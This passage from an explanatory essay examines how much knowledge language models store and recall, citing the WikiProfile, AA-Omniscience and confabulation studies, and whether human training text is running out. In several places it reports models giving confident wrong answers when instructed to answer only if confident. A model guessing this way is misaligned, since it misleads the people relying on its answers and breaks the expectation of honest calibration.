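Suppose a model completes the passage about Love and Money correctly and passes both direct questions, but on one reverse question it names the right band only three times out of eight, a grade of 0.375. The model has encoded the fact but does not know it. If thinking raises the grade to 0.875 and the model also passes the other three questions, the profile is "recall with thinking". If thinking doesn't help enough, it is a recall failure.

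The table shows the five possible profiles and how common each one was in three models, as a percentage of facts.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
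| Encoding failure | No | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro had encoded but failed to recall 26% of the facts, and GPT-5 had encoded but failed to recall 34%. With thinking, these shares fell to 11% and 12%. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 87% of the facts it still failed to recall.

Newer models don't always store more facts. GPT-5.2 encoded 92% of the facts, slightly fewer than GPT-5, and recalled 76% with thinking, compared with 84% for GPT-5.

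In Gemma 3, a family of small open models from Google, encoding failures fell from 85% in the version with 1 billion parameters to 23% in the version with 27 billion, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that greater size mainly improves storage and does not necessarily improve recall. But a model can only fail to recall what it has stored, so recall failures tend to rise at first as storage improves. Recall did improve by a fairer measure, the share of encoded facts that a model recalls directly, which rose from 6% in the smallest Gemma to 47% in the largest.

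### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failed most often for facts from little-read pages. Calderon and colleagues compared the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited pages. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% from the least-visited pages and 84.6% from the most-visited pages, a gap about four times as large as the gap in encoding.

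Earlier researchers usually attributed models' errors about rare facts to a failure to store them. These results suggest that the largest models have stored many such facts but need help recalling them. However, these facts are rare only by Wikipedia's standards, since even its least-visited pages cover subjects that its editors thought deserved an article.

Models also did worse on reverse questions, a weakness known as the reversal curse. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but both reverse questions for only 74%. The difference disappeared with multiple-choice questions, and nine of the 13 models did slightly better in the reverse direction. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had stored the link in both directions and merely failed to produce the answer.

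The multiple-choice result has a simpler explanation. When "Love and Money" is one of the four options, a model can recall that band's bassist and check whether the name matches, which requires only the forward link from band to bassist. Both encoding tasks also test only the forward link, so a model that had never stored the reverse link would still count as having encoded the fact. Some of the failures that the researchers call "lost keys", meaning stored knowledge the model can't recall, could therefore be "empty shelves", meaning reverse links it never stored.

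### How thinking brings facts back

Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had encoded but couldn't recall without it. It helped most where recall without thinking was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on facts from unpopular pages and 11 on facts from popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which almost closed the gap between the two question types.

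It is not obvious why thinking should help with a question like where the band Oasis played its first show, since there is nothing to work out. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations:

- Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck.
- The model might infer the answer from other facts. It may know that Oasis came from Manchester and that a Manchester club called the Boardwalk put on new bands.
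- Writing down related details, such as the band's early history, might bring the stored answer within reach.

More varied answers would raise the chance that at least one of the eight is correct but lower the chance that nearly all are. Reasoning models improved on both measures, so variety can't be the main cause. The larger Gemma models were not specifically trained to reason, only told to think step by step, and for them thinking produced more occasional successes but fewer consistent ones. The benefit may therefore depend on training a model to think, although the model families also differ in size and data.

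It is harder to tell whether thinking helps models recall facts or infer them. Thinking helped reasoning models answer questions about at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded, a much smaller share than for encoded facts. This fits the idea that thinking mainly helps models recall what they have stored. But a model that has not stored a fact has probably stored fewer related facts too, so it would have less to infer from. Calderon and colleagues favor recall as the explanation because each question requires only one fact.

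If they are right, a model can score better on a knowledge test without having absorbed more knowledge, because developers can teach it to make better use of what it has already stored.

### How much the 95% figure can support

Calderon and colleagues looked for facts that models had probably encoded, so that even small models would have something to recall. They took these facts from the opening summaries of Wikipedia pages, choosing Wikipedia because developers are likely to favour it as training data. Some are obscure, such as the name of the wall around a church in Ollur, India. Even so, a model could store 95% of the study's facts but a much smaller share of what is in court records, doctoral theses or local newspapers. The researchers warn that the result may not carry over to other sources.

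The two pass rules are also unequal, since encoding requires one success out of two and knowledge requires four out of four. A hypothetical model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question, whatever its type, would appear to have encoded 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts and to know 0.9⁴ = 66% of them. Those figures are close to GPT-5's actual results, even though the hypothetical model is no worse at recall than at encoding.

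Real results aren't independent, because a model that passes one question about Bobby Paterson will probably pass the next. Rewording the questions also made no significant difference to success rates. The reverse questions matter more. GPT-5 directly recalled 65% of its encoded facts when it had to pass all four questions, and 83% when it had to pass only the two direct ones. About half of its recall failures therefore depend on counting a fact and its reverse as the same fact. In the other half, the model failed to answer a direct question about something it could complete in context.

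The lead-in may also help the model guess. The researchers' instructions for selecting passages include, as an example of a suitable one, a passage about the novelist Andrea Barrett that breaks off just before naming the 2003 prize for which one of her books was a finalist. The passage mentions that she had already won the National Book Award, so a reader who had never come across the fact might well guess the Pulitzer Prize.

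The study partly guards against guessing. A further filter removed answers that common sense could supply, and models had to do the encoding tasks without thinking. The appendix reports that encoding stays close to saturated in the strongest models even if they must be right at least 99% of the time. It also reports checks on the grader and the number of answers, but no test on passages written after a model's training ended. Such a test would measure guessing directly, because the model could not have stored those facts.

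Still, guessing would have to succeed very often to change the conclusion about these 2,150 facts. If GPT-5 could correctly guess 30% of the facts it had not stored, its true encoding rate would be 93% instead of 95%, and if it could guess half, the rate would be 90%. The choice of facts limits the result much more than guessing does.

### A test built from what models don't know

Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis selected their questions in almost the opposite way. An automated question writer drew facts from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and social sciences, and science and engineering. The questions were meant to be ones that only an expert in the field could answer. The team also tested them on leading models and used the results to keep the set difficult. As with Humanity's Last Exam, this filter partly explains the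 low scores at launch.

One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. An answer of 24.8 counts as correct, 25 as partly correct and 28.0 as wrong. Models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if confident.

The benchmark reports three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. The rest of those questions are ones it declined or got partly right.
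- The net score is 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions. It runs from −100 to 100, and declining costs nothing.

Only three of the 36 models tested at launch had a net score above zero, which is what a model would get by refusing every question.

An October 2026 revision of the test removed questions that models had saturated, according to Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the new total as 3,000 questions, half the original number. The best accuracy is now 79%, from Claude Fable 5.2. On the earlier leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience*, Fable 5.1 led with 67% and Fable 5, released in June 2026, had 65%.

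The table below converts the published figures into results per 100 questions. The counts of wrong answers were calculated from the hallucination rate for the first four models and from the net score for the last two, so the numbers are approximate.

| Model | Test | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
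| Grok 4 | Original | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% | 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Revised | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |

The rise from 67% to 79% probably understates the improvement, because most models score lower on the revised test than on the original. But small differences between scores from early and late 2026 mean little, because Artificial Analysis (2026) also improved its grading in August, which raised scores slightly.

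Leaked questions don't seem to explain the gains. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, scores on the two sets were almost perfectly correlated, and models averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions. If models had memorised the published questions, they should have scored higher on them.

Extra computation while answering doesn't explain much of the high score either. With effort set two levels below the maximum, Fable 5.2 still gets 77%, a drop of 2 points, compared with a drop of 8 points on Humanity's Last Exam. The small drop is what one would expect if most of the questions test stored facts. It is consistent with the finding that thinking aids memory, because even the lower setting allows plenty of thinking, while Calderon and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking.

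### What a low hallucination rate can hide

Fable 5.2 knows far more than Claude 4.5 Haiku and gives fewer wrong answers, but its hallucination rate is more than twice as high. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. Fable 5.2 fails on few questions, but when it does, it usually gives a wrong answer.

A model can also get a low rate by declining almost everything. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon share the lowest rate on the current leaderboard, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, is next at 8%. Another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had a rate of 1% on the original test. These low rates don't show that the small models are close to saturation.

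Even so, the 4% shows how quickly this weakness can shrink. GPT-5 earned no points for avoiding hallucinations on Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score, and its rate here was 81%. Its developers could have lowered that rate by training it to decline more often, without teaching it any new facts. Hallucination is partly a failure to judge when an answer is good enough to give, though the AGI score classifies it as a failure of memory retrieval.

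### Why both results can hold

GPT-5's figures of 95% and 39% differ partly because the researchers tested it in different ways. The model had to complete a passage for the first figure, but for the second it had to answer a question without a passage and be confident enough to try. On WikiProfile, the benchmark that Calderon and colleagues built, GPT-5 recalled 84% of the facts with thinking enabled but no passage, so the missing passage accounts for 11 of the 56 points between the two figures.

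Most of the remaining difference must come from the choice of facts. Calderon and colleagues looked for facts that models had probably stored, and Jackson and colleagues looked for facts that models would probably miss. Neither set is a representative sample of human knowledge, so neither percentage estimates how much of that knowledge models have absorbed. The revised AA-Omniscience is even less suited to estimating this, because it drops questions once models can answer them, so models will always appear to fall short of saturation.

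Giving models lead-in passages for the AA-Omniscience facts they miss would settle more of the question. If models completed most of these passages correctly, storage saturation would extend well into specialist knowledge. Until someone runs this experiment, the claim of saturation is well supported for encyclopaedic facts but remains open for other knowledge.

### An S-shaped law for memory

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tried to measure how a model's recall depends on its size and on how much has been written about a topic. They asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. The SourceVerify service checked each reference's title, authors, year and other details against online databases, and a language model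 judged its relevance to the topic. They combined the two results into a quality score from 0 to 1.

SourceVerify's results matched human ratings 94.4% of the time, and it never marked an invented reference as real. Matthew Smith, the lead author, co-founded the service, so the team left Smith's ratings out of this check.

For 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

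quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*). The function σ is an S-shaped curve. It stays near 0 when *z* is very low, climbs steeply around the middle and flattens out near 1. Because both quantities enter as logarithms, each tenfold increase adds a fixed amount to *z*. A topic with a tenth as many works needs about twice as many parameters for the same quality.

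These are the scores the formula predicts for the most and least covered topics:

| Parameters | Climate change | Rural school dropout prevention |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| 10 trillion | 0.97 | 0.81 |

The last two rows go beyond the models used for the fit. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only some of them for each token, actually scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, a well-covered topic, and 0.43 on rural dropout prevention, an obscure one.

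Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the obscure topic, about 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. Both figures are long extrapolations, but they imply that making models larger, with no other changes, would add rare knowledge slowly and at great expense.

The proposed explanation, called superposition, is that a network stores more concepts than it has independent directions to represent them, so the concepts overlap. When the network recalls one fact, it then also picks up interference from others. Repeating a fact in the training text strengthens its signal, and a larger network reduces the interference. Smith and colleagues use this explanation to motivate their formula but do not claim to have derived the formula from it.

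The models' correct references show the same pattern. The real papers recalled by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model could recall less famous work. The smallest Llama, with 1 billion parameters, offered nine references on political science, eight of which were Robert Dahl's 1971 book *Polyarchy* with different years.

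### What the law leaves unexplained

Model size and topic frequency together explain 60% of the variation in quality. Quality differed by as much as 0.23 between models with the same number of parameters, so training methods and data matter too. Smith and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they estimated how often a topic appeared in it from the number of published works.

The comparison between topics is also somewhat unfair. A model asked about climate change can choose the ten most famous of more than a million papers, but on a topic with 32 works it has to name almost a third of them or offer loosely related papers, which get half credit for relevance. Some of the drop in quality would therefore occur even if the model remembered the typical paper on each topic equally well.

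Most importantly, this experiment measures recall without a lead-in, and the 16 models behind the formula did not use thinking. Calderon and colleagues found that these conditions hide many facts that large models have stored, especially rare ones. A score of 0.43 could mean that DeepSeek V4 Pro never stored most of the papers on rural dropout prevention, or that it stored many but couldn't recall them. If it stored them, thinking and better training would improve recall much more cheaply than scaling to 50 trillion parameters.

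### What a trillion parameters could hold

Storage capacity is a rough check on these explanations. Smith and colleagues report that Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated that a language model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters could store about two trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes.

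Picking out one name from a million takes about 20 bits, because 20 yes-or-no questions can distinguish 2²⁰, or roughly 1,050,000, possibilities. At a generous 100 bits per fact, a trillion-parameter model could store 20 billion facts, or nearly 3,000 for each of English Wikipedia's roughly seven million articles. Even if half the capacity went to grammar, reasoning and other skills, the rest could easily hold an encyclopaedia. Some models are larger still. Elon Musk has said that Grok 4 has three trillion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis' benchmark announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

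At an estimated two bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens can store only a tenth of a bit per token. That is far too little to keep the text word for word, and it would still be too little at four bits per parameter. Training rewards storing whatever most improves the model's predictions, which favours facts that appear often over those that appear only once.

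Large models have stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts they were tested on, which is unsurprising because other websites repeat much of what Wikipedia contains. Lack of room is probably not the main reason they miss a fact from an obscure paper. A model that can store twenty billion facts has room for that paper's contents, and developers could help it learn them by repeating or rephrasing the text during training. They would first have to decide which texts deserve the effort.

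### When a model can look things up

A model with a search engine doesn't need to store facts such as the heating value of coal coke. Gaps in its knowledge therefore matter less for AGI timelines, unless the definition of AGI excludes search. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition excludes it when assessing memory.

Artificial Analysis argues that stored knowledge still matters because a model needs it to search for the right thing. Its example is a user who asks about "MCP" when the context makes clear that this means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that hasn't learned the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and get useless results. Calderon and colleagues add that remembered facts are faster to use and easier to combine.

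These arguments apply mainly to the common background of a field, which the largest models appear to have stored. For the rarest facts, a model that can search most needs to notice when it doesn't know the answer. When Fable 5.2 fails to answer an AA-Omniscience question correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time instead of declining, even though it is told to answer only when confident. A model that guesses like this when it has a search engine may never search.

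## Whether the supply of human text is running out

Even a model that remembered everything it read would know only what developers had given it to read. A shortage of text could also slow progress well before models reach that limit. The scaling law published with the Chinchilla model in 2022 shows why. It estimates a model's loss, the average penalty −ln *p* for predicting the next token, as

loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

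where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens of training text, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. *E* is the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A larger network shrinks the second term and more text shrinks the third. If *D* stops growing, the third term stays the same however large the network becomes.

Developers get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation with about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about 6 calculations per parameter per token, so a run of *C* calculations needs

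*D* = √(20*C* / 6)

tokens, and a hundred times the computation needs ten times the text. Without more data, "you can't really scale up your models efficiently anymore", as Tamay Besiroglu, co-author of the best-known forecast of a shortage, says in PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data*.

### When demand overtakes supply

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made that forecast in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024). They estimated how much usable public text exists and projected the year in which growing training sets would match it in size.

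The revised estimate starts from Google's index of about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each number gave a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is too poor to train on, and the researchers thought developers could use 10% to 40% of it after removing duplicates. Developers can also get more from the usable text by training on it several times. If a fifth of the text is usable and repetition triples its value, the stock is equivalent to 510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revision, gives this as its central estimate, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

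The largest training sets of 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. The table extends that trend, with the stock of human text growing by 5% a year, the middle of the researchers' range.

| Year | Largest training set (trillion tokens) | Usable stock (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | 300 |
| 2025 | 24 | 315 |
| 2026 | 58 | 331 |
| 2027 | 138 | 347 |
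| 2028 | 332 | 365 |
| 2029 | 796 | 383 |

Demand overtakes supply during 2028, which is also the median date in Epoch AI's full model. The model's 80% interval runs from 2026 to 2032. Demand grows so quickly that even if the stock of text were ten times larger than estimated, the date would be less than three years later.

The 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half of them from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections, and that repeating data a few times during training did little harm. The first forecast failed because it defined usable text too narrowly, and the second could fail for the same reason.

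Progress would continue after the text ran out, because developers could keep enlarging their networks while training on the same text. Epoch AI calculates that this would be worth up to a hundredfold increase in computation before the gains levelled off, or about three more years of progress if computation keeps growing around fourfold a year.

### Where training stands in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a newer estimate of the stock of human text, but there are newer figures for demand. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations to train, the highest estimate for any notable model, according to Our World in Data. By the square-root formula, that corresponds to 56 trillion tokens, very close to the table's figure for 2026. Villalobos and colleagues expected text to run out at about 5 × 10²⁸ calculations, 53 times as many. At the 4.3-fold annual growth that Our World in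 Data reports for notable models, training compute would reach that level in mid-2029.

Astra's real training set could be much smaller or much larger. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, the estimate of computation includes fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) now takes most of the computation in training, according to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*. If only half of Astra's computation went to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, the formula gives 40 trillion tokens.

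However, developers often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller network trained for longer is cheaper to run. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) puts the ratio for leading models at up to 100 times the Chinchilla level. A ratio that high would multiply the text needed by √100 = 10, so Astra's full computation would need 560 trillion tokens, more than the whole estimated stock. Whether a developer has already run short therefore depends heavily on its ratio of tokens to parameters, which outsiders usually can't see.

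Pretraining that no longer improved models would be a more direct sign of trouble. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's measurements of pretraining loss for 13 base models, all tested on the same sample of the company's code, which it had kept out of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then began to fall with GPT-5.3.

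*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. This means the probability that models gave the correct token grew by about 2% a year before that date and about 17% a year after it.

This is good evidence against the claim that pretraining has stopped working, but weaker evidence that human text is still plentiful. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same results plotted against training computation, which would help separate the effect of bigger runs from that of better data. The test sample is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, although Mowshowitz doubts it. The sample is also all code, which developers can generate and check by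 computer, so a model could improve at predicting it without its developer having found any new human writing.

*Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) says that a long-running Stanford study reached the opposite conclusion, that scaling was hitting limits. It was published twelve days before OpenAI's figures, so the study's conclusion could not reflect them.

The effect of a shortage also depends on how much earlier progress came from data. Patel and Han trained small models using the published methods and public text collections of different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, while better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. The 2019 collection had about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later collections drew on the whole web, with trained filters selecting the most useful pages.

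Both improvements have limits, because there is only one web to collect and filtering can improve a fixed collection only so far. Patel and Han therefore think pretraining progress would stall if generated text added little, though they have no particular reason to expect it to add little. Their largest runs used about a ninety-millionth of Astra's computation, and careful selection probably matters less for a large network because it can store more of its training text.

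### Reading the same text again

The first large study of repeated training text, by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023, was encouraging. As *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises it, training on the same text up to about four times was almost as good as using new text. Further repetition helped until about the 16th pass and was useless by the 40th.

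Later experiments found that repeating training text can make a model worse. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained networks of 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, and after enough passes their loss on new text began to rise. The networks were overfitting, or learning quirks of the training text that don't hold elsewhere. Muennighoff's formula can't predict such a rise, because it assumes repeated text becomes less useful but never harmful. His team excluded most of the overfitted runs when they fitted the formula.

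*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that larger networks overfit faster. It also reports that strong weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training, cut overfitting by about 70%.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how much new text a repeated or paraphrased token can replace. They kept the Chinchilla formula but replaced *D* with

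*D* + η*D*′

where *D*′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens and η is the value of each, from 0 for worthless to 1 for as good as new. As *D*′ grows, η falls, so the total benefit approaches a ceiling. The table shows that ceiling, calculated from their fitted formula for 20 new tokens per parameter. A value of 4 means that endless repetition is worth at most four times the original text on top of the original.

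| Parameters | Ceiling for repetition | Ceiling for paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| 600 million | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| 70 billion | 0.6 | below 0.01 |

Qin and colleagues trained models only up to 600 million parameters, so the last two rows are extrapolations. If they hold, repeating text would make it worth about 1.6 times as much to a 70-billion-parameter network, instead of the three times assumed above. The usable stock would fall from 300 trillion to about 160 trillion tokens, but that would bring the shortage forward by only about nine months.

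### Text written by models

The poor result for paraphrasing seems to conflict with earlier studies. Qin and colleagues cite one in which rephrased web pages made training about three times as fast, and another in which a mixture with 30% rephrased text made it 5 to 10 times as fast. But in those studies paraphrasing helped models reach a given loss sooner, whereas getting past a shortage would require reaching a lower loss from a fixed collection of text. Qin's team also used a small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to write the paraphrases, and a stronger one might write more useful versions.

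Models can also write large amounts of new text without a source document. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day in 2024. That is 36.5 trillion words a year, close to their estimate of all the high-quality text in Common Crawl, the main public archive of the web.

Training models repeatedly on the output of earlier models can cause model collapse, in which they lose the rare parts of the original data. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 10,000 human documents, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case a successor trained only on those documents can't learn it. Common facts are much more likely to survive, but large models already know them. Generated text is therefore least reliable as a source of the rare facts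 that large models are most likely to lack.

Villalobos and colleagues note that keeping human text in the mixture reduces the problem, but human text is getting harder to find among new web pages. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) reports a Pew finding that more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's launch show signs of AI authorship.

People may also be publishing less. At Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, the number of new questions fell from over 200,000 a month to under 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, according to Huxiu's *AI 正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026). The share left unanswered rose from 19.9% to 25.7%. A decline in publishing hardly changes the forecast date, because the existing stock of text is much larger than a year's additions. But models need new text to learn about a programming tool released last month, and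 many of the people who would have discussed it publicly now ask a model privately.

### Video, private messages and old books

Images and video add little training data for their file size. Villalobos and colleagues count an image or a second of video as about 30 tokens. By that measure, the web's images amount to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion (about 1.4 million years of footage). They concluded that this would not prevent a shortage, because demand more than doubles every year.

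Private writing is a larger source of text. Social platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens. Using all of it would delay the shortage by about a year and a half but seriously violate people's privacy. The text also belongs to competing companies, and much of it is low quality.

Developers can buy some material instead. News Corp and the *Financial Times* licensed their journalism to OpenAI in 2024. More recently, AI companies have been buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million, according to TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*. A million books of 80,000 words hold about 100 billion tokens, or a three-thousandth of the estimated stock. The purchases make sense if the companies want well-edited text or facts that never reached the web, but they add little to the total.

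Villalobos and colleagues calculate that paying 10 million people to type 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Expert writing is affordable only in small amounts, but a few thousand worked solutions can teach a model a skill that is poorly explained on the web.

### Learning from practice

Models can train without new human text by learning from their own correct solutions to tasks with checkable results. 80,000 Hours argues that this largely solves the shortage of data. Unlike most web pages, these solutions show every step of the reasoning and have passed a check.

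Reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without lowering its pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss. On a scale of general capability, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4o scored 127, and Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Lorica also reports Anthropic's view that a deliberate cap on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. A shortage of text would give them the same incentive.

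But practice mainly improves what a model can do with its knowledge. Solving algebra problems will not teach it who played bass in an obscure band. Reinforcement learning also works best where answers are easy to check. 80,000 Hours finds some carry-over to other fields, such as o1's improvement in legal reasoning, and suggests that models can grade work in business strategy or writing. Those grades are less reliable than a computer's check of a proof, so progress in those fields should take more computation. Reinforcement learning has also grown from a tiny fraction of training computation in 2024 to more than half, so from now on it can grow only about as fast as the total.

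Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had predicted a change of this kind in a talk in December 2024. He argued that computation keeps growing but data does not, because "we have but one internet", and that pretraining as people knew it would therefore end. He suggested agents, generated data and longer reasoning as possible successors, and gave no date for superintelligence. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

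David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, went further in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Their argument has three steps:

1. Developers have used most of the human data that is good enough to improve a strong model, or soon will.
2. Human data can't contain theorems or inventions that nobody has yet thought of.
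3. An agent that acts and observes the results produces its own data, and that data gets better as the agent does.

Their example of the third step is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. They expected agents to eventually learn from real consequences over months or years. A fitness assistant, for instance, might learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps.

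The argument is weakest in cases like that example. A proof checker returns a result almost at once and accepts only valid proofs, whereas a heart rate takes weeks to change and can do so for many reasons besides the assistant's advice. Agents can collect this sort of experience, but much more slowly, and they may draw the wrong conclusions from it.

Silver and Sutton wrote that progress from human data alone was already slowing. OpenAI's figures support this for the period up to late 2025, when its pretraining loss barely changed and most of the gains came from reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton's optimism about fields where answers can be checked also looks justified, given how much models have since improved in mathematics. But pretraining sped up again in 2026, so the slowdown was not permanent, and neither they nor Sutskever has been proved right about the end of pretraining.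 80,000 Hours thinks companies had slowed the growth of pretraining because reinforcement learning was a better use of computation, not because pretraining had failed. Today's leading models are also still far from the agents Silver and Sutton envisioned, since they do most of their practising before release.

### Knowledge that isn't in public text

Running out of public text would not mean that models had learned everything people know. A baker can tell by touch when dough is ready, and an experienced nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse before the monitor does. They often can't say what they are responding to. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit. Other knowledge is written down but private, such as a factory's maintenance logs, a bank's reasons for refusing loans, or a drug company's notes on compounds that failed.

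Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people have uploaded about 3,100 trillion tokens of text, including private messages, and that the indexed web holds 510 trillion, or about a sixth. The difference gives a rough idea of how much text is out of reach, though it leaves out anything that never went online.

Speech is a larger source still. Matthias Mehl and colleagues found in 2007 that students who wore recorders spoke about 16,000 words a day. If that is typical, the world's eight billion people speak as many words in a little over three days as the indexed web contains. But word counts are a poor measure of knowledge. Most conversation would teach a model nothing new, while a retiring engineer's explanation of why a particular pump keeps failing may exist nowhere else.

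The shortage is also uneven across languages and fields. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, although about one person in six lives in China. If Chinese pages are of average length, the indexed web has fewer than 7 trillion tokens of Chinese, which is less than the largest training sets of 2024 contained. The Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also lists medical data, mathematical text and high-quality code as scarce.

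Text in one language can partly make up for a shortage of text in another, as *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* notes in its review of earlier work. A model that has learned chemistry in English does not need to learn it again in Yoruba. But English text won't contain the name of a plant remedy that only Yoruba speakers discuss, and many smaller languages have hardly any text to collect.

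A model could pick up much of this missing knowledge as a new employee does, by reading a firm's records, asking colleagues and learning from its mistakes. It would need both access to the firm and the ability to retain what it learned there, and GPT-5 scored zero on that ability.

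## Whether models produce knowledge that nobody had

Some knowledge is in neither public text nor private records because nobody has it yet. If language models can produce it, they can keep advancing after they have learned most of what people have written. Models have discovered a great deal since early 2025, when Patel and Wyeth could still argue that they had discovered nothing important. But some kinds of discovery are much better evidence of general intelligence than others.

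### Four kinds of novelty

A result that nobody had before can be any of these:

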